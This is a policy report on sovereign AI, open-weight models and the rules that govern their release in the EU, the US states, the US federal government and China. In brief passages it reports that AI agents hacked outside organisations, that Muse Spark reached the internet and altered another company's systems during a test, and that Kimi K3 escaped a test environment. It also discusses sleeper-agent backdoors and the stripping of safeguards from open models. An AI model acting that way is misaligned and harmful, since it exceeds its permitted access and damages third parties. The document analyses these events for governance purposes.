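The United Arab Emirates shows how a country might try to combine American chips with Chinese models. It accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for access to the chips. Yet in September 2025, a few months after a huge American-backed data centre was announced there, Emirati developers released K2-Think, a flagship reasoning model based on China's Qwen.

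Distinguishing Chinese services from Chinese model weights that run locally could reduce the political risk. The Little Tech Association, which represents start-ups, suggested this to the US government in July. It accepted that models a foreign adversary controls or operates remotely may deserve stricter rules in government and critical infrastructure, but it did not think those rules should apply to public weights on domestic machines, provided that no foreign party kept control, remote access or access to the data. This distinction fits how withdrawal works, but it doesn't address the possibility that the weights themselves contain something harmful.

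### What the weights don't reveal

Running a model offline stops it from sending data abroad or receiving instructions from there, but it doesn't change what the model has already learned. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Chinese open model that denies the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. A hidden backdoor, as in a "sleeper agent", would also remain after the model was moved to a domestic server. Further training can correct the faults that testers find, but they can't be sure they have found them all.

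Lin and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, therefore set a stricter standard. They describe a model as the product of a chain of materials and computations. A training program turns a collection of text into weights, another program updates those weights using more data, and so on. A model counts as "fully open and sovereign" only if every step leading to it is public and free of proprietary dependencies. Someone who found objectionable material in the training data could then remove it and train the model again. Most open-weight models don't qualify, because their developers publish only the final weights.

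To show that this is feasible, Lin and colleagues trained a model from scratch on public data, using only a handful of chips for most of the work. But the model is a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, and they rule out competing with the leading companies in coding or general reasoning. Their project shows that a university can fully control a small tool, but a model that could run a tax office would have to be far more capable.

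Publishing the training data doesn't automatically expose hidden behaviour either. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of words, and a backdoor is designed to be hard to notice. But once a tester suspects something, the published data gives them a way to trace and fix it. An open-weight model is still an improvement on a closed foreign one, because local testers can examine the weights and run as many tests as they like without the supplier knowing.

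Work by Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, gives some idea of how much a local team can change an open model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company retrained Qwen3.5, a large Chinese open-weight model. The original scored 52% on the company's test of political neutrality, and the retrained model scored 97%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83% and GPT-5.4 scored 84%. Among other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 scored just over 30%, but GLM-5.2 scored 91%.

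Changing the model's values made it less safe. The team also produced a version called Snowdon, which is Qwen3.5 retrained mainly to change its values. Its neutrality score rose to 85%, but its score on adversarial safety tests fell from 96% to 79%, and its robustness score fell from 67% to 42%. The finished Thomson model regained most of the lost safety and robustness, but still scored slightly below the original Qwen3.5 on both. A government that adapts a foreign model to local values should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.

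### The people and money needed to adapt a model

Chen and colleagues argue that a company can call its AI sovereign even if it started with somebody else's weights, because sovereignty is a spectrum and insisting on complete ownership would leave most institutions with nothing. A company that retrains a model gains control over its private data, its tools, the values it trains for and the timing of updates. It still has no control over the original training data and depends on foreign chips.

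Their costs make partial control look attainable. No more than three dozen engineers and scientists developed the models in three months, using at most 368 high-end chips. The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000, about 1% of the roughly $40 million spent on the whole programme, which included staff, experts and infrastructure that the company can reuse. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of under $10 million for a national model probably applies to a lighter adaptation, or to a team that already has its tools and staff.

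The larger Thomson model averaged 78.5% on the company's tests, compared with 73% for Qwen3.5, 75.7% for Kimi K3 and 79.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These averages make the model look somewhat better than it is, because more than half of the tests were in law, tax and journalism, the fields the company trained for. The political neutrality test alone accounts for about a third of the gain over Qwen3.5. The model's coding score fell slightly, from 44% to 40%, while Kimi K3 scored 67%. This weakness would matter a great deal to a government that wanted a fallback for defending its networks, though it hardly matters to a legal publisher.

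The Thomson project is good evidence that an institution can make an open model better at its own work, but weaker evidence that it can keep up with the frontier generally. It also suggests that a small country could probably find $40 million more easily than it could find three dozen people with the right experience. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* reports that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy for advanced AI engineers, and that many of its best researchers leave for the United States.

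CFG adds that commercial suppliers provide servers, safety tools and legal compliance along with the model, and keep improving them. A public body that chooses open weights has to build all this or assemble it from several companies. If it lacks the staff, it will end up hiring a contractor. That may be sensible, but its freedom then depends on whether it can replace the contractor.

### If developers stop publishing

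The supply of open models depends on a few companies that could stop releasing them. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has said that the company's Muse Spark model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Internal reviews had found that, before safeguards were applied, the model's chemical and biological abilities crossed Meta's "high risk" threshold. Chavez notes that many national projects will need a new base if Meta keeps its future models closed, and that Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach to Qwen. Baker cites a Reuters report that China may consider its own limits on access to its best models.

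The Muse Spark decision puts safety and sovereignty in conflict. A developer that withholds a dangerous model is doing what a safety standard would require. But the effect on countries that built on Llama is the same as if Meta had withheld the model for commercial reasons. A common standard for open release would create the same conflict, because the better it worked, the more often the strongest models would be unavailable to countries that can't make their own.

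Existing copies would keep working, and their owners could keep improving them. Chen and colleagues think that after a few generations of retraining, it matters little where the first weights came from. But Lin and colleagues warn of a "dead end", because weights alone don't let anyone rebuild the model with different data or a new design. Which of them is right probably depends on how fast the best models improve. A country could use an ageing model for years as a reliable assistant for civil servants, but it would need newer models to match new methods of attack.

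Falling costs help a little. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost less than $10 million to reproduce in 2026. A determined country can therefore always build an older model, even if open publishing ends, though it would then fall behind.

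By late 2026 there were also more alternatives to Chinese models. Mistral, the leading French developer, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, The Next Web reported. CFG had judged Mistral's earlier models to be 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems, and more expensive to use. Perhaps for those reasons, no new national project in the Sovereign AI Index chose Mistral as its base after February 2025. Large 4 gives European governments a reason to reconsider Mistral.

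Amazon's Ergo is an American alternative to Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's measure, a government that chose Ergo would give up nearly three months of progress, a small loss for many public services. Washington could not withdraw copies that Europeans had already downloaded, though they might hesitate to respond to an American shutdown by adopting another American model. Washington could still stop Amazon from publishing the next version, so the sensible precaution is to be able to run models from more than one country.

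### Europe's Technological Sovereignty Package

The European Commission announced its Technological Sovereignty Package in early June 2026, days before the American order. The package contains policies and legislative proposals meant to make Europe more competitive and independent in technology. Its Open Source Strategy encourages public administrations to use open-source technology, promotes open-source components in critical infrastructure and aims to build a developer community across Europe.

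Europe starts from a weak position. CFG estimates that the EU has only 5 to 6% of the world's AI computing power. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and start four or five very large data centres, each with about 100,000 chips. Europe will have to import the chips, and its industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as America's. Given this, using open models trained by others is the quickest way for Europe to become less exposed to a shutdown. There is disagreement over what else Europe should expect from open models.

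Baker argues that a project needs more than an open licence. It also needs a clear technical aim, a capable team, shared decision-making, a product that people want and an organisation to look after it. Open-source programmers protect themselves through the right to "fork" a project, which means copying it and developing it separately. When Oracle acquired the MySQL database, the original developers worried about its direction and used this right to create MariaDB, which they could do because they knew the software. A European ministry that downloads a Chinese model has a similar right but did not help build the model, so Baker wants an exit plan for every such adoption.

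Baker would require publicly funded projects to meet at least the Open Source Initiative's definition, and would give more funding and computing time to those that shared more of their data and code. Baker would also reserve part of Europe's public computing for open projects, score openness in government purchasing, and judge success by how many people choose to use the results.

CFG puts more weight on safety and accepts closed models more readily. It recommends that governments permit openness "in proportion to demonstrated safety", with few restrictions on weaker models and stricter evidence requirements for more dangerous ones. It would use some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing to support European open-weight developers, especially in cybersecurity, public services, small businesses and research. But it opposes a general requirement to buy open models, because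 forcing a hospital to use one when a closed model is clearly better would harm the service and might discredit the whole policy.

Mistral's Mixtral model failed the Open Source Initiative's trial assessment, so a similar release could not meet Baker's minimum, whereas CFG names Mistral as a company Europe should buy from. Baker's rule would direct money to projects that teach Europeans how to build models, while CFG's would do more to keep a European supplier in business now. CFG's approach seems better as a fallback against a shutdown, since a ministry mainly needs a good model it is allowed to keep. Baker's is better for research funding, because open weights alone would leave the next team with little to learn from.

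They also disagree about secrecy. Baker calls "secret is safer" a recurring mistake and recalls that Firefox, the browser Mozilla developed in public, raised security standards for all browsers. The comparison works for the software around a model but less well for the weights, because Mozilla's users mostly wanted its security fixes, while some people who download a model want to keep the dangerous version. CFG's graduated approach accounts for this, though it would sometimes deny European countries the model they most wanted to download.

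CFG suggests that purchasing rules could require exit options from proprietary systems, and Baker similarly wants an exit plan for adopted open models. By Tran's standard, neither measure would be worth much until a ministry had moved a service to its stored weights and kept it running.

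## What do current rules require of developers who publish their models?

A ministry that keeps an open model as a fallback depends on whatever testing the developer did before publishing it, and the law often requires very little. The European Union has the most detailed rules. California requires the largest developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The US federal government runs a voluntary review that reportedly exempts open models. China closely regulates AI services for its own public but has so far let its companies publish the weights of very capable models.

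| Jurisdiction | Where the main safety duties begin | Treatment of open models | Formal penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Normally above 10^25 training operations | Less paperwork below that level, no exemption above it | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California | Above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Same as closed models | Up to $1 million per violation |
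| New York, from 2027 | Similar to California | Same as closed models | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| US federal review | Unpublished | Reportedly exempt | None |
| China | When a company offers a service to the public in China | Same rules for services built on open and closed models | Orders to correct or suspend a service, and penalties under other laws |

### What the EU excuses and what it still requires

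The EU AI Act sets duties for providers of "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Most well-known language models qualify. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with it, but the Commission will enforce the Act on that basis.

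*Article 53* of the Act requires these providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there.

The provider of a free and open-source model doesn't need a representative or either set of documentation. The Commission's reasons for the exemption are that open models help research and the economy, and that a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. The provider still needs the copyright policy and the summary of training content, because weights reveal little about the training data or about whether the developer respected copyright.

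This reasoning justifies only part of the exemption. A company building on an open model can learn much of what it needs from the published files. But the documentation for regulators covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found, which nobody can learn from the weights.

Some models described as open do not qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer must not charge for any of this. The Commission lists research-only licences and special conditions for companies with many users among the terms that disqualify a model. Meta's Llama licences do not qualify because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. The Commission also counts it as charging when a developer lets people use a model free for some purposes but demands payment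 for commercial or large-scale use. Some of the leading Chinese models may be disqualified for this reason. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of the revenue of outside companies that host their models.

The EU allows more safety restrictions in open-source licences than the Open Source Initiative does. The Commission accepts restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. It also lets developers verify users before letting them download a model, although the licence must allow those users to pass the model on to people the developer hasn't checked.

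### Why the exemption ends for the most capable models

The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the criteria. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and the computers that hold it, and test the model, including with simulated attacks. The open-source exemption doesn't cover these models, so an open-source developer has all these duties and must also provide the documentation it could otherwise skip.

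The exemption ends here because its main justification is transparency. Publishing the weights lets other people test a model, but it doesn't show that anyone has tested it or made it safer. The Commission therefore says that an open licence is "not sufficient" to excuse the provider.

A developer may argue that its model is less capable than its training computation suggests, but the Commission won't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to treat a highly capable model as free of systemic risk. Safeguards count only towards the developer's duty to reduce that risk. This rule is sensible for open models, given how quickly people have stripped the safeguards from Llama and Gemma.

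The developer's duties after release are harder to determine. The Commission expects providers to assess and reduce risks continuously for as long as a model is in use. The Act doesn't forbid the open release of such models, but the guidelines don't explain how much a developer must do about copies it no longer controls. The answer could determine whether open release remains practical at this level. A regulator could accept thorough testing before release and good warnings afterwards, or it could decide that publishing the weights was itself a failure to reduce the risk.

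### Working out the 10^25 threshold

Comparing a model with "the most advanced" ones is difficult, so the Act uses a shortcut. It presumes that a model belongs in the stricter category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. For large language models, the Commission suggests the estimate

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

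The Commission gives this formula for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them, so P should be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

DeepSeek-V3 was at a third of the threshold, yet it was the basis for R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

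For GLM-5, released in February 2026, Z.ai published figures of 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24.

By this estimate, GLM-5, one of the leading open models of early 2026, used about two-thirds of the training compute set as the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, but adding 30% would bring GLM-5 only to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

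Later training could push GLM-5.2 over the 10^25 threshold. The Commission counts nearly all computation that improves a model, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the developer discards. It also treats a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life. If Z.ai built GLM-5.2 on the original GLM-5 training run, it has to add the new computation to the old, and an extra 46% would take the total past 10^25. Whether GLM-5.2 crosses the threshold matters because it was the best open model at hacking before Kimi K3.

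Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A model trained on as much text as GLM-5 would cross it with about 58 billion active parameters, just over 2% of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 both activate more than 5% of theirs.

These calculations suggest that the threshold identifies very large training runs, but that developers can now build a powerful model without one. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes this easier. The Commission doesn't count the computation used to train the stronger model, so a developer can gain much of that model's ability while reporting a modest total. If Amodei is right about how much distillation helps Chinese developers, a computation threshold will miss some of the models he worries about most.

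The Commission can place a model below the Act's threshold in the stricter category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. But it has to notice the model first, and the stricter duties begin only when it notifies the provider of its decision. If an open model's weights are already public by then, the duties come too late to require testing before release, when it could have done the most good.

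The regulator also depends on developers to report their own figures. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that providers can claim to be below the threshold and that regulators lack the means to check. That is probably too pessimistic about open models, because anyone who downloads one can count its parameters. But the number of training tokens and the amount of later training are harder to verify.

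### What the AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It prefers to hold technical discussions with a provider first, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the discussions don't resolve a problem, it can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that in serious cases the Office may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

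Openness makes it easier for the Office to test a model but harder to recall it. The Office can download an open model and test it without anyone's permission. By contrast, CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) recounts that the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. A recall of an open model, however, doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

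The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says the requests showed that the Office expected companies to have their documentation ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that more than 30 companies received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission has not published the full list. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many developers of open models the Office has questioned.

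The first real test of the EU's AI Act involves closed models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. One difficulty is that the Act's definition excludes models that a company is still using for research or development before it puts them on the market. The investigation will show how firmly the AI Office enforces the Act, but it won't settle what developers who publish their models must do after release.

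The Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Office gained its powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Providers also have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

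The Act is hardest to enforce against foreign developers. It applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, points out that this didn't help much with DeepSeek. Italy banned the company's app on data-protection grounds within 72 hours, but people could still download the weights. Cerqueira Da Costa argues that the EU has little power over a developer that has no European office and gives its model away, because there are no assets to seize or sales to threaten. He compares such developers to Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that has left about €100 million in European data-protection fines unpaid.

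That comparison doesn't fit every open developer. Moonshot and Alibaba also sell access to their models and want a share of other companies' hosting revenue, so they would lose revenue if European customers stayed away. Some of those customers will also want evidence of compliance before they adopt a model. A laboratory with no business in Europe could more easily ignore the Act, and it might publish an equally dangerous model.

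### California and New York

No American statute lets the federal government require safety measures for frontier models as the AI Office can, so the main binding duties come from the states. A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator that took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold ten times the EU's, and like the EU's rules it counts later fine-tuning by the developer toward the total.

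A developer of such a model must publish basic information about it when releasing it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise its assessment results with each new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

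SB 53 doesn't exempt open models, but its requirements are largely compatible with publishing weights. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, and they only have to report incidents they discover, which they can still do after release. The framework it requires must explain how the company protects unreleased weights, so the law doesn't treat publication as a security failure.

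SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If Meta rated the risk of a model covered by the law as "high" and released it anyway, California's attorney general could seek a penalty because the company had broken its published framework. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a covered model, which Meta didn't do for its open models in 2025. But each company writes its own framework, and the state doesn't set a level of danger that would prevent release.

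SB 53 accounts for marginal risk by excluding the danger from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore compare its model with a library or a search engine, but not with a recently released open model. This avoids the problem Özcan and colleagues criticized, in which the baseline shifts as new models are released.

The law's main weakness is its threshold of 10^26 operations. By the estimate above, training GLM-5 took about a fifteenth of that. If Kimi K3 was trained on the same amount of text as GLM-5, it would reach the threshold only if it used about a fifth of its parameters for each token, which would be unusual for a model of its type. California's law may therefore not apply to Kimi K3, despite the model's hacking ability. The revenue test would also excuse many start-ups from the most demanding duties,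 however capable their models were.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause could have been especially demanding for open developers, who would have had to judge the risk from every future modification. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended act omits the prohibition.

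Both laws could still be overturned. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself, so that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting its own requirements, it would remove most of the rules that now apply to American developers of the largest open models.

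### A federal review that leaves out open models

Executive orders are a weak basis for safety standards. They direct federal agencies, but they can't create duties for companies unless a statute already gives the president that power. The next president can also cancel them. President Biden's 2023 order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, and Özcan and colleagues note that Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 AI order has the same limits.

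By August 2026 the Trump administration had started a voluntary safety review for new frontier models. Open-weight models made by American companies are reportedly exempt, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026), *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the exemption appears to cover Chinese open models too. He calls the review voluntary in name only, because the government could impose export controls on a company that refused. Companies had reason to take that threat seriously after what happened to Anthropic in June.

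MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. They feared the administration would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign went too far, since opposing a ban doesn't require exempting open models from safety checks.

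MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. An outside testing company set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, which let version 1.1, a closed model, reach the internet and alter another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy says it makes no sense to test the later version less rigorously just because Meta plans to give it away. According to security researchers he cites, Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment but didn't break into anyone else's system.

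One argument for the exemption is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone with bad intentions will remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. This isn't very convincing, since the developer of a closed model can block abusive customers, and distillation produces a different model instead of unlocking the original. A better answer is that testers can examine what an open model does without its safeguards. OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals before testing it, and a government could do the same with any open model.

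Supporters of the exemption also argue that a review is of little use if the government can't keep a model that fails it off the market, and that once the weights are public, a ban would mostly affect law-abiding companies. MacCarthy compares this argument to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them, and points out that many countries restrict guns successfully. He thinks American law could reach the websites and cloud companies that most people depend on, though he accepts that reaching foreign services would require international cooperation. The supporters' objection applies mainly to models that are already public. A review before release could influence an American developer while it still had the only copy.

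The way the review works provides a stronger argument for the exemption. An unpublished framework backed by an informal threat gives officials a lot of discretion, and small developers would find it hardest to know what they had to do. An American start-up might give up on open release while Chinese companies continued to publish their models. Brookings made a similar point about national rules that penalise openness. Instead of granting an exemption, the government could publish its criteria and apply them only to the most capable models.

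The current exemption gives companies a perverse incentive, because a developer can avoid the review by publishing its weights, a decision it can't reverse. The government can still test open models, as it did with Kimi K3, but it had no agreed way to respond to worse results.

### Whether the White House Accord reaches open releases

On 29 September 2026 the administration introduced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

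These commitments apply to companies, so they cover open releases only indirectly. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have published open-weight models, and an auditor examining how one of them decides what to release could reasonably review those models too. But the six companies do not include Amazon, which makes Ergo, the leading American open model, or any Chinese developer.

If the January standards require companies to test a model without its safeguards before releasing it, they could improve open releases considerably. If they concentrate on monitoring customers and controlling access, they will mostly affect closed models. A company could withdraw from a voluntary commitment, although the threat of other government action might make it hesitate.

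### China's rules for services and its policy on weights

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must obtain its training data lawfully, keep forbidden political content out of its answers, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can order a company to correct or suspend a service.

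The measures apply to services whether the model behind them is open or closed. They don't cover a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so publishing weights doesn't by itself trigger these duties. But the best-known developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, also run chatbots in China, so they have to comply.

Özcan and colleagues found that China's measures concentrate on content, intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to the unexpected abilities of advanced models. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, notes that developers build some political discipline into the model weights. A foreign user who downloads a Chinese model may therefore be affected by China's political rules, without any assurance that anyone has tested whether the model could help make a weapon.

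In Webster's reading, the Chinese government wants both openness and security in AI, knows that these aims can conflict, and has not decided exactly how to balance them. (Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security.) President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "We must … encourage open source and openness". Some observers thought this settled China's policy, but Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi also called for greater awareness of risk, for AI to remain secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. The 2023 measures similarly require the state to give equal weight to development and security.

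China's official language on open source leaves room for a change of policy. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that Chinese doesn't distinguish between "open-source" and "open-weight", and that the state news agency Xinhua has used the same term for chip designs. The government could stop the release of powerful weights and still say it supported open source. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that state support contributed substantially to the growth of Chinese open models but may not continue.

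For now, China has good reasons to allow open releases. They spread Chinese technology abroad, attract investors and talented staff to its start-ups, and undercut expensive American models. They also help companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. Beijing could stop a release through its export-control catalogue or by pressuring the company, so Webster infers that officials didn't consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote after Kimi K3's launch that he had not expected Beijing to still allow the open release of such a capable model, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

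Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the government's mind, because it already monitors the internet closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. He thinks it is more likely to change course after cyberattacks on Chinese systems or a demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon. Officials might then stop the most advanced releases, or they might let publication continue but require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals.

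Chinese experts have also told Webster that being behind the United States gives China some protection, since American companies will probably run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to respond. This protection depends on the Americans noticing the dangers and telling others about them. It also depends on the lag between closed and open models, which may be long enough to block a single release but too short to write a new safety rule.

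In August Webster asked whether Chinese officials would accept an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. In November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about as good at hacking as Mythos. Beijing either accepted that level of hacking ability or thought Moonshot's attempt to reduce it was enough. China has not published a threshold from which other governments could tell which is true, or when it would stop the next release.

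## Which proposed standards would keep open release legal?

Neither the EU, the United States nor China has published a level of hacking ability at which a developer must keep its weights private. Researchers, companies and lobby groups have proposed several ways to fill this gap. Nearly all of these proposals would let developers keep publishing most models but would treat the most capable ones differently. They disagree about who should decide.

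Suppose a small American company wants to publish the weights of a model called Heron. The company removes Heron's refusals and tests it on a simulated corporate network like the one the British and American governments used to test Kimi K3. Heron completes the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Assume that any proposal with a limit sets it at two in ten. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times, so Heron would be capable at hacking but not among the best models. Suppose also that Heron is harmless in biology, and worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is already public.

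### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues would sort open models into tiers by how safe their developers can show them to be. Before release, a developer would assess its model against specific threats. Most models would probably pass, and developers would publish their weights online as they do now. If a model failed but was clearly useful to science, the developer could give copies to researchers whose credentials it had checked, as UK Biobank does with its volunteers' medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment for experimenting without access to the weights. A model too dangerous for any of these arrangements would stay unpublished.

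Verified access is riskier for weights than for medical data. A leak from UK Biobank would seriously breach privacy, but a researcher who leaked a model's weights would cause the release that the developer had decided against. The licence would at least have to forbid researchers from passing the model on. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model with that restriction doesn't count as open source, so its developer wouldn't qualify for the EU's lighter paperwork.

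Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, because formal international standards take too long. They point to the "safety case" used by Britain's AISI, in which a developer makes precise claims about a system's safety and supports them with evidence and argument. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. They don't propose a numerical limit, and they acknowledge that the institutes have different priorities. Britain's focuses on the most advanced models, while Singapore's seems more interested in particular applications.

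Experts can also agree on the facts but disagree about how urgent the risk is. Özcan and colleagues compare a US National Academies report on AI and biology with one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that making a biological weapon with AI still required considerable human expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised design tools, while RAND tested general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. Institutes that relied on different reports might well set different limits.

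Heron would probably qualify for verified access. It exceeds the limit, but people who defend networks could learn from it.

### Green, yellow and red zones

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a more detailed version of tiered release. Z.ai, a leading open developer that makes the GLM models, helped write it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, even though the standard could stop Z.ai from publishing a model.

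The framework covers only open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, provided the risk is acceptable even with the safeguards removed. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or to a restricted group, or offers it only through its own servers while it decides whether to release the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

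A developer places a model in a zone by considering how people will use it, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could make it do by fine-tuning it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. They would set the limit lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can screen its customers, whereas published weights reach everyone at once. Different kinds of users also make one another more dangerous. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for unskilled users to download.

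The hardest part to apply is society's ability to withstand harm. Tse and colleagues observe that the same model may be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a poorly prepared one. But a developer cannot publish weights to one society at a time. A London bank with a large security team and a rural clinic with ten-year-old software would face the same model on the same day. The developer must either judge by the clinic and hold back many models, or judge by the bank and accept that the clinic may be harmed.

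Z.ai tried staged release with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then gave wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Yet GLM-5.3 wrote the Firefox exploits described on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Early access may have helped the partners prepare, but the model was still useful to attackers once its weights were public.

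The framework has "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes. If two successes in ten crosses a yellow line, the company releases Heron in stages and may eventually publish the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. If it crosses a red line, the company has to suspend the release.

### How one company decided

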